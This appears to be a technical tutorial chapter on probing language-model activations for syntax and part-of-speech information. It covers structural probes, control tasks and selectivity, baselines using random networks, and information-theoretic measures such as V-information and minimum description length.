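Edge probing identifies the relation between two given words, but researchers may also want to know which words are related. In a dependency tree, which shows the grammar of a sentence, each word except the root attaches to one other word, its head. Hewitt and Liang trained a bilinear probe to find the head of word i by giving every word j the score h_jᵀAh_i, where A is a learned table of weights. The bilinear probe found the right head 89.0% of the time, compared with 92.3% for an MLP probe. The MLP probe was also better at a random version of the task (93.0% against 82.4%), so its lead may again come from memorising.

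### The structural probe

The two probes for grammatical relations described so far handle one pair of words at a time. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the activations of a sentence reflect its whole dependency tree. They measured the distance between two words as the number of edges on the path between them in the tree. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on the same work, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". Here "store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four edges away from it in the tree, while "chef" is one edge away.

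The structural probe learns a single matrix B for all sentences, such that

|B(h_i − h_j)|² ≈ d(i, j),

where d(i, j) is the distance between words i and j in the tree. Training minimises the absolute difference between the two sides over all pairs of words, and divides each sentence's total by the square of its length so that long sentences don't dominate.

"Dogs chase cats" shows how this works. Both nouns attach to the verb, so each is one edge from "chase" and they are two edges from each other. Suppose the activations have only three numbers:

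- dogs: (1, 0, 5)
- chase: (0, 0, −2)
- cats: (0, 1, 4)

The third number is high for the nouns and low for the verb, so it might represent word class. Let B be the matrix with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which keeps the first two numbers and drops the third.

| Pair | Edges in the tree | Squared distance before applying B | Squared distance after applying B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, chase | 1 | 50 | 1 |
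| chase, cats | 1 | 37 | 1 |
| dogs, cats | 2 | 3 | 2 |

To get a tree from the distances, researchers compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. This tree wrongly links "dogs" to "cats" before B is applied, but links both nouns to the verb afterwards. A trained B would normally mix all the entries of the activation instead of keeping some and dropping others.

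Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones, but did not establish why. The example suggests a possible reason. For plain distances of 1, 1 and 2, "dogs", "chase" and "cats" have to lie on a straight line with "chase" in the middle. In "Dogs often chase cats", the word "often" also attaches to "chase", so it should be 1 from "chase" and 2 from "dogs". The only point that fits is the one where "cats" is, but "often" and "cats" should be 2 apart. With squared distances, "often" can be one step from "chase" in a direction at right angles to the other two. Every edge can have its own direction in this way, as long as B has enough rows. Hewitt and Manning found no improvement beyond 64 or 128 rows.

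The main measure of success was the percentage of edges in the predicted tree that were correct, ignoring their direction. The score was 82.5% for layer 15 of BERT-large and 77.0% for ELMo's first LSTM layer. Replacing ELMo's trained LSTM layer with one that had random weights gave 59.8%, and linking each word to the next gave 48.9%. On ELMo's layer 0, which has no information about context, the probe scored 26.8%. A square matrix B for vectors of 1,024 numbers has over a million parameters, but it can learn little about parsing by itself because it has to use the same distance formula for every pair of words.

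Distances also leave out part of the grammar. "Cats chase dogs" has the same tree distances as "Dogs chase cats", though subject and object have changed places. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that the probe's distances are designed to represent only the presence of a relation, not its type or direction. Hewitt and Manning recovered the direction with another probe, training B so that |Bh_i|² matches the word's depth, the number of edges between the word and the root. The deeper of two linked words depends on the other. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) proposes a version of the structural probe that isn't restricted to linear maps, and *Derivational Probing* (2025) uses structural probes to study how syntax builds up across successive layers.

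#### The parser objection

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, questioned whether probing for syntax needs a special method. They kept the structural probe's distance formula and the size of B, but replaced the loss with one from an ordinary parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. This loss is the total length of the correct tree minus the total length of the shortest tree. With the squared distances in the table, the loss is 87 − 40 = 47 before applying B and 0 afterwards.

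The parser's task is easier because it only has to put linked words closer together than unlinked ones, whereas the structural probe also has to place a word four edges away farther than one three edges away. On the last layer of multilingual BERT, the parser found more correct edges in seven of nine languages, leading by 11.1 percentage points in English. The structural probe did better in all nine when Hall Maudslay and colleagues measured how well the predicted distances matched the order of the true ones, but this advantage almost disappeared once they recalculated the distances from the predicted trees.

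Each method therefore did better on the measure closest to its own training loss, and two probes of identical size led to different conclusions about how much syntax the same layer contains. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively prefer counting correct edges, since parsing researchers understand that measure well, and argue that anyone who introduces a new measure should justify it. Hewitt and Manning had already accepted that a more powerful probe would parse better. They wanted to test the strict hypothesis that one distance formula reproduces the whole tree, and the order of the distances is a reasonable measure for that purpose. Hall Maudslay and colleagues' objection is convincing if the goal is only to find out whether a parser could use the layer. The comparison covered only the last layer, so it doesn't show whether the two losses would also rank layers differently.

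### Training decisions that change a layer profile

Even with the same kind of probe at every layer, the details of training can raise or lower parts of the profile.

**Regularisation.** Researchers can choose the penalty λ once for the whole network or separately for each layer. A single value treats layers equally only if their activations are of similar size. In ridge regression, if one layer's activations are ten times larger than another's, λ = 0.01 has the same effect on it as λ = 0.0001 has on the other. Standardising the activations removes most of this difference. Choosing λ separately on the development set lets each layer perform at its best, but the probes then differ in how freely they can fit the data. Hewitt and Liang found that a suitable penalty on the weights reduced memorising with little loss of accuracy, while dropout, which randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs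 and hidden units during training, did not do so reliably.

**Number of examples.** With little training data, a probe does best on layers where the property has a simple form, and more data can narrow the gap between layers. Hewitt and Liang cut their training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and 400. This reduced memorising in the part-of-speech task, but it also considerably lowered accuracy on the real labels in the task of finding heads. The number of examples should be the same at every layer. In speech models it may not be, because convolutions like DeepSpeech2's leave fewer activations to train on.

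Most researchers stop training when the score on the development set no longer improves. Tenney and colleagues checked this score every 1,000 steps on most tasks and stopped after 20 checks without improvement. Training for a fixed number of steps is riskier when comparing layers, because a layer with small activations needs larger weights, which take more steps to reach, and its probe may stop too soon. Hewitt and Liang tried limits from 100,000 steps down to 1,500 and found that stopping early didn't reliably prevent memorising.

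An MLP probe starts from random weights, so two training runs on the same layer can give different scores. Tenney and colleagues saw this on a small set of difficult pronouns with only 379 test examples, where some runs scored in the mid-50s and others in the high 60s. They averaged five runs, each on a random 80% of the training data, and got 61.4 for BERT-large and 54.9 for BERT-base. The 95% confidence intervals were about ±6 and ±3, so the difference could easily be noise. On most of their other tasks, the intervals were ±0.5 or smaller.

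Repeating a run takes little compute once the activations are stored, so researchers have little reason to report only one. The uncertainty also depends on the size of the test set. At 97% accuracy on 10,000 words, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.3 points, and wider if mistakes cluster in the same sentences. A peak 0.2 points above the neighbouring layers may therefore be due to chance. Because every layer's probe labels the same test words, researchers can compare two layers more precisely by counting the words that only the first layer's probe gets right and the words that only the second's gets right.

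## Setting baselines and controls

Whether 87.8% accuracy, the figure in Belinkov's example, is good for a probe depends on the task and the baseline. If the task is to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, 87.8% is only 9.5 points higher than the score from always giving the same answer, which is right 78.3% of the time in the data used in *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022). For POS tagging, always giving the most common tag is right for only 12.6% of the words in the same data, but giving each word its own most frequent tag is a much stronger baseline. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) reports that this method gets 89.9% on the Penn Treebank without using a network.

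Researchers compare a probe's score with lower bounds, which show how well a classifier can do with less information, and upper bounds, which show the best it could do.

### Lower bounds

The weakest lower bound is to guess the most common label every time. Because this baseline leaves much more room for improvement in some tasks than in others, researchers sometimes report the relative error reduction:

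(accuracy − baseline) / (100% − baseline)

A probe that scores 87.8% removes 86% of this baseline's errors if the task is part-of-speech tagging, but only 44% if the task is deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing.

The most-frequent-tag baseline gives each word the tag it most often has in the training data. It is hard to beat because most words nearly always have the same tag. But for supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours, Zhang and Bowman's baseline was only 71.6%. Supertags are therefore a better test of whether a layer contains information about context. The baseline also depends on the amount of training data. With 1% of the sentences, it fell to 81.8% for POS tags and 62.3% for supertags, so researchers should calculate it from the same sentences used to train the probe.

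This baseline doesn't work for labels of whole sentences, since few sentences occur twice. Researchers can instead train a classifier on which words a text contains. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which tracks how moral distinctions emerge while a language model trains, uses TF-IDF, a word count that gives less weight to words found in many texts. For one of its datasets, the probe on activations has to beat this classifier by at least 10 percentage points. (No probe could meet that requirement if the word counts alone gave more than 90%.)

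Static word embeddings are usually a stronger baseline, because words with similar uses have similar vectors, so a probe can often predict the tag of a word that wasn't in its training data. It's worth choosing embeddings that suit the language. *'Layer su Layer'* (2026) probes BERT and related models for an Italian noun-preposition-noun construction. Its baseline is FastText, which builds vectors from parts of words and so handles Italian's many word endings better than GloVe, which an earlier study used.

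The network's own layer 0 is a useful baseline because it was trained with the higher layers. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, part-of-speech (POS) accuracy at layer 0 was 90.6% for their best language model and 90.2% for a network with random weights. Both scores are close to the most-frequent-tag baseline because layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every context, so a probe can do little better than predict the word's usual tag. The most-frequent-tag baseline is therefore a lower bound for the higher layers and roughly an upper bound for layer 0.

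### Networks with random weights

To find out what training contributed to the higher layers, researchers keep the network's architecture, replace its weights with random numbers and train a new probe on the resulting activations. Zhang and Bowman compared random LSTMs with LSTMs trained on four tasks: translation, language modelling, predicting neighbouring sentences and reproducing the input. Their probe was an MLP with 1,000 hidden units. The table gives the probe's percentage accuracy on POS tags for three of the networks.

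| Network | Probe's training data | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | all | 90.2 | 93.7 | 90.5 |
| Translation, 5 million sentences | all | 90.2 | 95.9 | 96.0 |
| Language model, 63 million sentences | all | 90.6 | 96.7 | 96.9 |
| Random weights | 1% | 79.1 | 74.5 | 68.7 |
| Translation, 5 million sentences | 1% | 88.2 | 92.9 | 92.1 |
| Language model, 63 million sentences | 1% | 89.7 | 94.8 | 94.3 |

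With all the data, the language model's best layer beat the most-frequent-tag baseline on POS tags by 7.0 points, and the random network's best layer beat it by 3.8. More than half of the language model's improvement therefore required no training of the network. On supertags, the language model gained 21.5 points over the baseline and the random network gained 13.8. The random network also did better on POS tags than a network trained to reproduce 63 million sentences, which reached 91.8%.

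Random networks do well because random weights scramble information without destroying it. Every word still has its own vector at layer 0, and the LSTM mixes in the vectors of neighbouring words in the same way every time. With enough examples, a probe can memorise which combinations of words go with which tag. To test this explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to predict a nearby word from the activation at another word, choosing from about 1,000 words. Probes on the random networks did better than probes on any of the trained ones. The trained networks' lead in predicting tags therefore can't come from preserving more information about which words are nearby.

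With 1% of the data, the random network's best contextual layer scored 74.5%, below the baseline of 81.8%, while the language model lost only about two points. The random network's score fell so far because memorising combinations of words takes many examples. A small training set can therefore separate trained from random networks more clearly than a large one.

#### Random speech networks

*Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020) made a similar comparison for speech. It studied a transformer speech recogniser, a recogniser built from GRUs (recurrent units similar to LSTMs), and a GRU network that matched pictures to spoken captions. Linear probes predicted phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. A local probe used the activation at one moment to predict the phoneme at that moment, while a global probe used activations pooled over a whole recording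 to predict which phonemes occurred in it.

In the GRU networks, local probes did almost as well with random weights as with trained ones, and even with random weights they did better in the higher layers than in the lower ones. Chrupała and colleagues suggest that each recurrent layer recombines the sound features and mixes in a little of what came just before, which can make phonemes easier to separate. In the transformer with random weights, accuracy stayed flat across the layers. Its attention mixes in the whole recording from the first layer on, so little local information stands out.

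Unlike the local probes, the global probes showed a clear gap between GRU networks with trained and random weights from the first recurrent layer on. Averaging a random network's activations over time produces a vector near zero, which is of little use to a probe. Chrupała and colleagues point out that with local probes alone, they would have concluded that training has only a weak effect on how recurrent networks encode speech sounds. Earlier studies of phonemes, including Belinkov and Glass's, used local probes and reported no scores for random networks.

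#### Random transformers

Probes also score low on text when the transformer has random weights. Li and colleagues found that an MLP probe's accuracy on POS tags was 94.0% for GPT-2, an early left-to-right language model, and 47.9% for the same network with random weights. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) reports that probes are considerably less accurate on untrained BERT than on trained BERT. Probes on untrained BERT also need more dimensions, 14 at layer 1 compared with 5 for trained BERT.

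Still, 47.9% is far above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns about results that are well above chance but no better than a random network's. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond, having run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper recommends comparing a trained network with randomised versions of it, and reports that this eliminates some false findings in probing and makes others much smaller.

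A single random network is a weak comparison because its score depends partly on luck. If training made no difference, a trained network would have only a 1 in 100 chance of outscoring every one of 99 random networks. Researchers can also randomise only one block to test whether a result depends on what that block learned.

### Upper bounds

Belinkov's survey lists three kinds of upper bound: the accuracy of people on the same task, the best published result, and the accuracy of a model trained directly to predict the labels. The directly trained model gets the whole sentence and can adjust all its weights, while a probe gets only frozen activations. A probe accuracy of 87.8% is close to what is possible if this model scores 89%, but far short of it if the model scores 99%.

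Agreement between human annotators limits what a high probe score can show. If two annotators agree on only 95% of the tags, a probe that scores 97% has probably learned the habits of whoever labelled the corpus.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's control task, the random tagging mentioned in the previous section, measures how much a probe can learn by memorising words. For POS tagging, it works as follows:

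1. Give every word type in the corpus a random tag from the 45 POS tags. Draw common tags more often than rare ones, so that each tag covers about as many words as before.
2. Replace the real tags in the training, development and test sets with these random tags.
3. Train another probe of the same kind, with the same settings, on the same activations.
4. Subtract its accuracy on the random tags from the original probe's accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

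Suppose that the test set consists of "I book a room" and "The book is long".

| Word | Real tag | Random tag |
|---|---|---|
| I | pronoun | verb |
| book | verb | adjective |
| a | determiner | noun |
| room | noun | noun |
| the | determiner | pronoun |
| book | noun | adjective |
| is | verb | determiner |
| long | adjective | verb |

Suppose also that a linear probe and an MLP probe each get seven of the eight real tags right, but the linear probe gets two of the random tags right and the MLP probe gets six. The linear probe's selectivity is 87.5 − 25 = 62.5 points, and the MLP probe's is 87.5 − 75 = 12.5 points. The MLP probe could have memorized most of the real tags, while the linear probe probably relied on something else in the activations. If "room" doesn't occur in the training set, a probe can only guess its random tag, so seven out of eight is about the best possible score on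 the control task.

For the task of finding a word's head, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: the word always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

#### Selectivity of ELMo's layers

The results for POS tags are below. The first row is for an LSTM with random weights that reads ELMo's trained word vectors, so only its handling of context is untrained.

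| Activations | Linear accuracy (%) | Linear selectivity | MLP accuracy (%) | MLP selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Layer 1 has higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity. Judged by accuracy alone, layer 2 also seems hardly better than the random LSTM. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes use a word's identity as a clue to its part of speech, and that word identity is harder to read from layer 2. A probe that does well on layer 2 has to rely more on what the network learned about context.

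Almost all of the change in ranking comes from the random tags. From layer 1 to layer 2, the linear probe's accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the real tags and by 6.0 points on the random tags, from 71.2% to 65.2%. A layer can therefore become more selective just by losing information about which word it represents, without gaining any about part of speech. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents parts of speech better, though the probe predicts them slightly more accurately from layer 1.

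The ranking of the layers is less clear for finding heads. Hewitt and Liang write that layer 2 was more selective for all their probes, but their table gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2. Only the MLP probe was more selective on layer 2, scoring 1.4 there and −1.0 on layer 1.

### Problems with control tasks

Random tags are simpler than real ones in that they never depend on context. "Book" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best possible model for such a task is a pure memoriser, and that the task may be fairly trivial and unlike natural language. Selectivity can be negative when the control task is easier than the real one. In head-finding, the MLP probe on the random LSTM did 9.0 points better on the random rules than on the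 real ones. The paper proposes control functions, which alter the activations instead of the labels, though Belinkov cites later work that found the two approaches almost equivalent.

A control task also penalises a probe for capacity it may not be using on the real task. An MLP probe that can memorise most of the random tags hasn't necessarily memorised the real ones, since it may have found an easier way to predict them. Hewitt and Liang compared the mistakes of ten MLP probes with those of ten linear probes. The MLP probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns but often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, which the corpus tags as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP probes picked up signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them. If so, the extra capacity affected the results, but not through memorising individual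 words.

The score on a control task, and therefore selectivity, depends on the activations as well as the probe. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, an MLP probe's accuracy on random tags fell from 69.6% to 45.7%, and a linear probe's fell from 48.8% to 35.8%. With LSTMs, however, Hewitt and Liang's probes memorised more from the random network than from ELMo.

The two kinds of control can disagree. Li and colleagues also tried a method without a separate probe, training a series of vectors to put before the text so that GPT-2 itself output the tag. With random weights in GPT-2, this method got 13.1% of the real tags right, barely more than guessing the most common one, which suggests that it learns very little on its own. But with trained weights it got 74.5% of the random tags right, making it less selective than either probe, possibly because the trained network makes word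 identity easy for the added vectors to use. Li and colleagues trust the comparison with random weights more.

#### Beyond single words

Control tasks suit labels of words, but Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to apply them to properties of sentences. If each sentence gets a random label, a probe can't use what it memorised, because the test set contains different sentences. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) describes Probe-Ably, a toolkit that assigns random labels to the examples if the user doesn't supply a control task. When no example recurs in the test set, the resulting selectivity is little more than how far the probe's accuracy on the real task exceeds chance.

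For labels that belong to two words, *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) gives each pair of word types a random label. There are more pairs than words to memorise, and this alone will tend to make the same probe more selective on pairs than on single words. The two selectivities are therefore hard to compare.

A control task can also test for a shortcut other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying works more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by recognising only the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes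 any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average difference was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Signs of a misleading result

If probe accuracy varies across layers in the same way in a trained network and a random one, the architecture may be the cause. Zhang and Bowman's probes predicted POS tags better from layer 1 of a random LSTM than from layer 2. The same was true of most of their trained networks and of the translation networks that Belinkov and colleagues had studied. In the random network, layer 1 contained more information about a word's immediate neighbours and layer 2 more about distant words, which may explain the pattern. A peak at layer 1 is therefore poor evidence that training put part-of-speech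 information there. Plotting accuracy by layer for both networks together shows where training made a difference.

A score close to the most-frequent-tag baseline suggests that the probe may have used only the identity of the word. One of Zhang and Bowman's networks, trained on a million sentences to predict neighbouring sentences, scored 88.6% at layer 1, which could seem high without the baseline of 89.9% for comparison. Scoring the probe only on words that don't have their usual tag, such as "book" as a verb, is a useful check. The baseline gets all of these wrong by definition, so any correct answers must come from something other than the word's usual tag.

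High accuracy with low selectivity is harder to interpret. Li and Subramani tested 19 models on English, and linear probes on the early layers predicted the lexeme with 80% to 100% accuracy but with selectivity close to zero. They conclude that surface correlations explain most of the accuracy. However, "walked" always belongs to the lexeme *walk*, so predicting lexemes, like the control task, is largely a matter of recognising words. We should therefore expect low selectivity even if the network represents lexemes well. For inflection, which many words share, selectivity was between 40 and 60 points.

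Selectivity is more informative when researchers vary the probe's size. Ferreira and colleagues advise watching for the point where accuracy keeps rising but selectivity starts to fall, because the probe is then large enough to fit random labels. They also put more trust in a difference between two layers if it appears with probes of many sizes.

A difference between layers or networks may be smaller than the spread between random seeds. Rerunning the probe shows only part of this spread, because the weights of a random network also depend on a seed. Zhang and Bowman tried two random networks. Their supertag accuracy at layer 1 was 85.4% and 85.3% with all the training data, but 60.9% and 62.0% with 1% of it. Using a small training set clearly separates trained networks from random ones, but it also makes a one-point lead meaningless.

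## Measuring how easily a property can be read

Accuracy measures only how often a probe's top guess is correct, not how confident the probe was, how many examples it needed or how large it had to be. Since 2020, researchers have proposed several other measures, partly in response to an argument that almost every layer contains the same amount of information about a given property.

### The data-processing argument

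*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* begins with the entropy of the labels:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

This is the average number of bits needed to specify a label to someone who knows only how common each label is. For the 16 POS tags in the paper's English data, it is 3.61 bits (it would be 4 if all the tags were equally common). H(T | R) is the average number of bits still needed by someone who also has the activation R. The mutual information is the difference between the two:

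I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

An activation is computed from the sentence S, so by the data-processing inequality it can't contain more information about a word's tag than S does.

The paper argues that it can't contain less either. It assumes that no two words in context ever get exactly the same activation, which is plausible because a chance match between two vectors of several hundred real numbers is vanishingly unlikely. (The paper ignores the rounding that computers do.) Some function, however complicated, could then recover the sentence from the activation, so

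I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S).

Computing a layer's activation R from a sentence S can't add information about the tag T, and neither can recovering S from R. If S can be recovered exactly, I(T; R) must equal I(T; S), so mutual information can't rank one such layer above another, or above the text itself.

The assumption fails for layer 0 if a word has the same vector in every context. It also fails for left-to-right models, where a word's activation can't depend on the words after it.

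The argument also has a consequence for the choice of probe. Researchers can't calculate H(T | R) directly, but they can measure a probe's cross-entropy on test data, using base-2 logarithms to get an answer in bits. This is an estimate of

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL(p‖q).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities q are from the true ones p and is never negative. A better probe makes this term smaller and the estimate more accurate, so the paper recommends the most powerful probe available. It rejects Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a layer that encodes the tags and a probe that has learned the task, because the two are the same in terms of mutual information. It also accepts that, by this reasoning, a perfect probe would teach us about the language and nothing about the network.

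### Control functions

To put a probe's result in context, the paper compares the activation R with c(R), where the control function c removes some of the information. Its control functions identify the word that an activation belongs to and return a fixed vector for that word, such as its fastText embedding. The gain is the number of bits that the activation adds to this vector:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

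The paper estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 MLP probes for each entropy estimate and keeping the best. For English POS tags, the cross-entropy was 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits. BERT did better than fastText on POS tags in only five of the languages, and in Turkish the gain was −0.13 bits. On labels for grammatical relations, which depend more on context, the gain was positive in all eleven languages, ranging from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 in English.

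A true gain can't be negative, because c(R) is computed from R. The negative estimates arose because the probe came closer to the true probabilities with fastText than with BERT. So even with the best of 50 probes, the estimates depended on both mutual information and how hard the tags were to learn from each kind of vector.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, rearrange the formula for cross-entropy to show this:

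H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p‖q)

A probe's cross-entropy can be low because the activations contain a lot of information or because the probe has learned the task well. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) conclude that Hewitt and Liang's distinction between these two explanations is valid after all.

Zhu and Rudzicz also compared control functions with control tasks, which randomise the labels instead. They showed that if both use cross-entropy and the randomisation is perfect, the errors of the two methods differ only by terms that don't matter for choosing a probe. They then ranked probes with over 10,000 different settings, once by selectivity and once by gain. The rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 means identical rankings.

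They describe this as high agreement, because the correlation is about as low when they keep the same control and only switch from accuracy to cross-entropy. That reading is generous. They measured selectivity in accuracy and gain in cross-entropy, so the low correlations may come from the different scores and not from the different controls. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor refutes the theoretical result.

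The two controls affect a layer profile differently. A word's fastText vector is the same whichever layer researchers probe, so subtracting the fastText score shifts the whole profile without changing the ranking of the layers. The score on a control task differs from layer to layer, which is why selectivity could reverse the ranking of ELMo's layers. Zhu and Rudzicz's derivation doesn't cover this case because they assume that the random labels are independent of the activations. In Hewitt and Liang's task, each word keeps its random tag, so an activation that identifies the word also determines the tag.

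### Usable information

If mutual information is the same for every layer, the cross-entropy can differ between layers only through the KL term, which depends on how hard the labels are for the probe to learn. Comparing layers then shows how easily a property can be extracted from each one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* accepts that researchers may have been interested in ease of extraction all along, and ends by urging them to define it more rigorously.

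Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give one such definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* and illustrate the problem with an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt the message, so it has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text. But someone with realistic computing power can learn the topic only from the plain text.

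They therefore measure information relative to a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty about a label Y that remains after observing X is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = inf_{f∈V} E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

H_V(Y) is the corresponding value for predictors that don't receive X, and the usable information is the difference:

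I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

V-information measures how much information about a property a probe can extract from a representation when the probe must come from a family of functions V. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing the representation can increase V-information. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, the processing only makes existing information more usable.

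In the earlier example of subject–verb agreement, suppose all four combinations of s (the subject's number) and v (the verb's) are equally common. Agreement then has an entropy of 1 bit. A linear probe can do no better than give agreement a probability of one half every time, which leaves the full bit of uncertainty, so the usable information for linear probes is 0. For MLP probes, it is 1 bit. Now suppose that the next layer of the network computes whether s and v agree and stores the result in a separate entry. The usable information for linear probes rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

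Measuring usable information takes almost no work beyond training the probe as usual. Researchers subtract the probe's cross-entropy on the test set from the entropy of the labels. The result is an estimate because the training data are finite. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error. This bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and is larger for richer families of probes.

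The definition doesn't specify which family of probes to use. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice as a hypothesis about how the network stores the property. A low value for linear probes may therefore mean only that the network doesn't store the property in a linear form.

### Description length

Usable information depends on how well the best probe in the family predicts the labels, but not on how many examples it takes to find that probe. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) also account for the number of examples by treating probing as a communication problem. Alice has the activations and their labels, and she must send the labels to Bob, who has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits this takes.

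If Alice and Bob already share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.014 bits when p is 0.99. Without a probe, they can treat all K labels as equally likely, and each label then takes log₂ K bits. For the 34 POS tags in the translation studies, that is about 5.09 bits per tag.

Bob doesn't have the trained probe at the start, and sending him its weights would be expensive. The online code avoids this by having both of them train the same probe as the labels arrive:

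1. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe, its random starting weights and the training procedure.
2. Alice sends the labels of a small first block at log₂ K bits each.
3. Both train a probe on that block. Because they start from the same weights and use the same data, they get the same probe.
4. Alice uses this probe to send the next block. The better it predicts the labels, the fewer bits she needs.
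5. Both train a new probe on everything sent so far, and they repeat the process until Bob has all the labels.

If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations),

where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and θᵢ stands for the weights of the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples.

Suppose Alice has 8,000 words to tag, split into blocks that end at words 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. The figures below are invented, except those in the first row.

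| Words sent | Words the probe was trained on | Layer A, bits per tag | Layer B, bits per tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | none | 5.09 | 5.09 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4,001–8,000 | 4,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The total is about 8,300 bits for layer A and 12,600 for layer B, compared with 40,700 if Alice sent every tag at 5.09 bits. Probes trained on all 8,000 words might be equally accurate on both layers. Layer B has the longer code because its probes needed more examples to reach that accuracy.

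The total grows with the number of labels, so researchers often divide the uniform code length by the total to get a compression score, which here is 4.9 for layer A and 3.2 for layer B. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses this score to compare how well networks encode features of speech sounds in languages with different numbers of sounds.

Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. Training minimises the total bits for the labels and the weights, and removes units that add more bits than they save. On ELMo's first LSTM layer, an MLP probe that began with two hidden layers of about 1,000 units each kept 55 and 35 of those units when trained on real POS tags, and 272 and 260 when trained on random ones. The two codes gave similar results.

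#### Real and random tags

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's control task on ELMo, using a large MLP probe with low selectivity. Their corpus has 45 tags. The code lengths below are for the online code, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
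| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode. Each word has one vector there and one random tag, so the probe can eventually memorise almost all the pairs, but only after many examples. The probe learns the pattern in the real tags early, but it still makes more mistakes on them in the end because some words have different tags in different contexts.

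This result also held when the probe's size changed. Voita and Titov tried ten sizes of MLP probe. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags than on the real ones with eight of the sizes, but the code was shorter for the real tags with all ten. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) also uses description length because the results of ordinary probes depend heavily on their settings.

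Probes on layers 1 and 2 were almost equally accurate on the real tags, and which was more accurate depended on the random seed. The code was clearly shorter for layer 1, but selectivity was higher for layer 2.

#### Trained and random networks

Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a copy that kept its trained layer 0 but had random weights above it. The table gives the results for layer 1, with code lengths again in thousands of bits.

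| Task | Accuracy, trained (%) | Accuracy, random (%) | Code length, trained | Code length, random | Code length, layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS tags | 97.8 | 95.7 | 192 | 294 | 462 |
| Grammatical relations | 94.0 | 90.3 | 74 | 106 | 175 |
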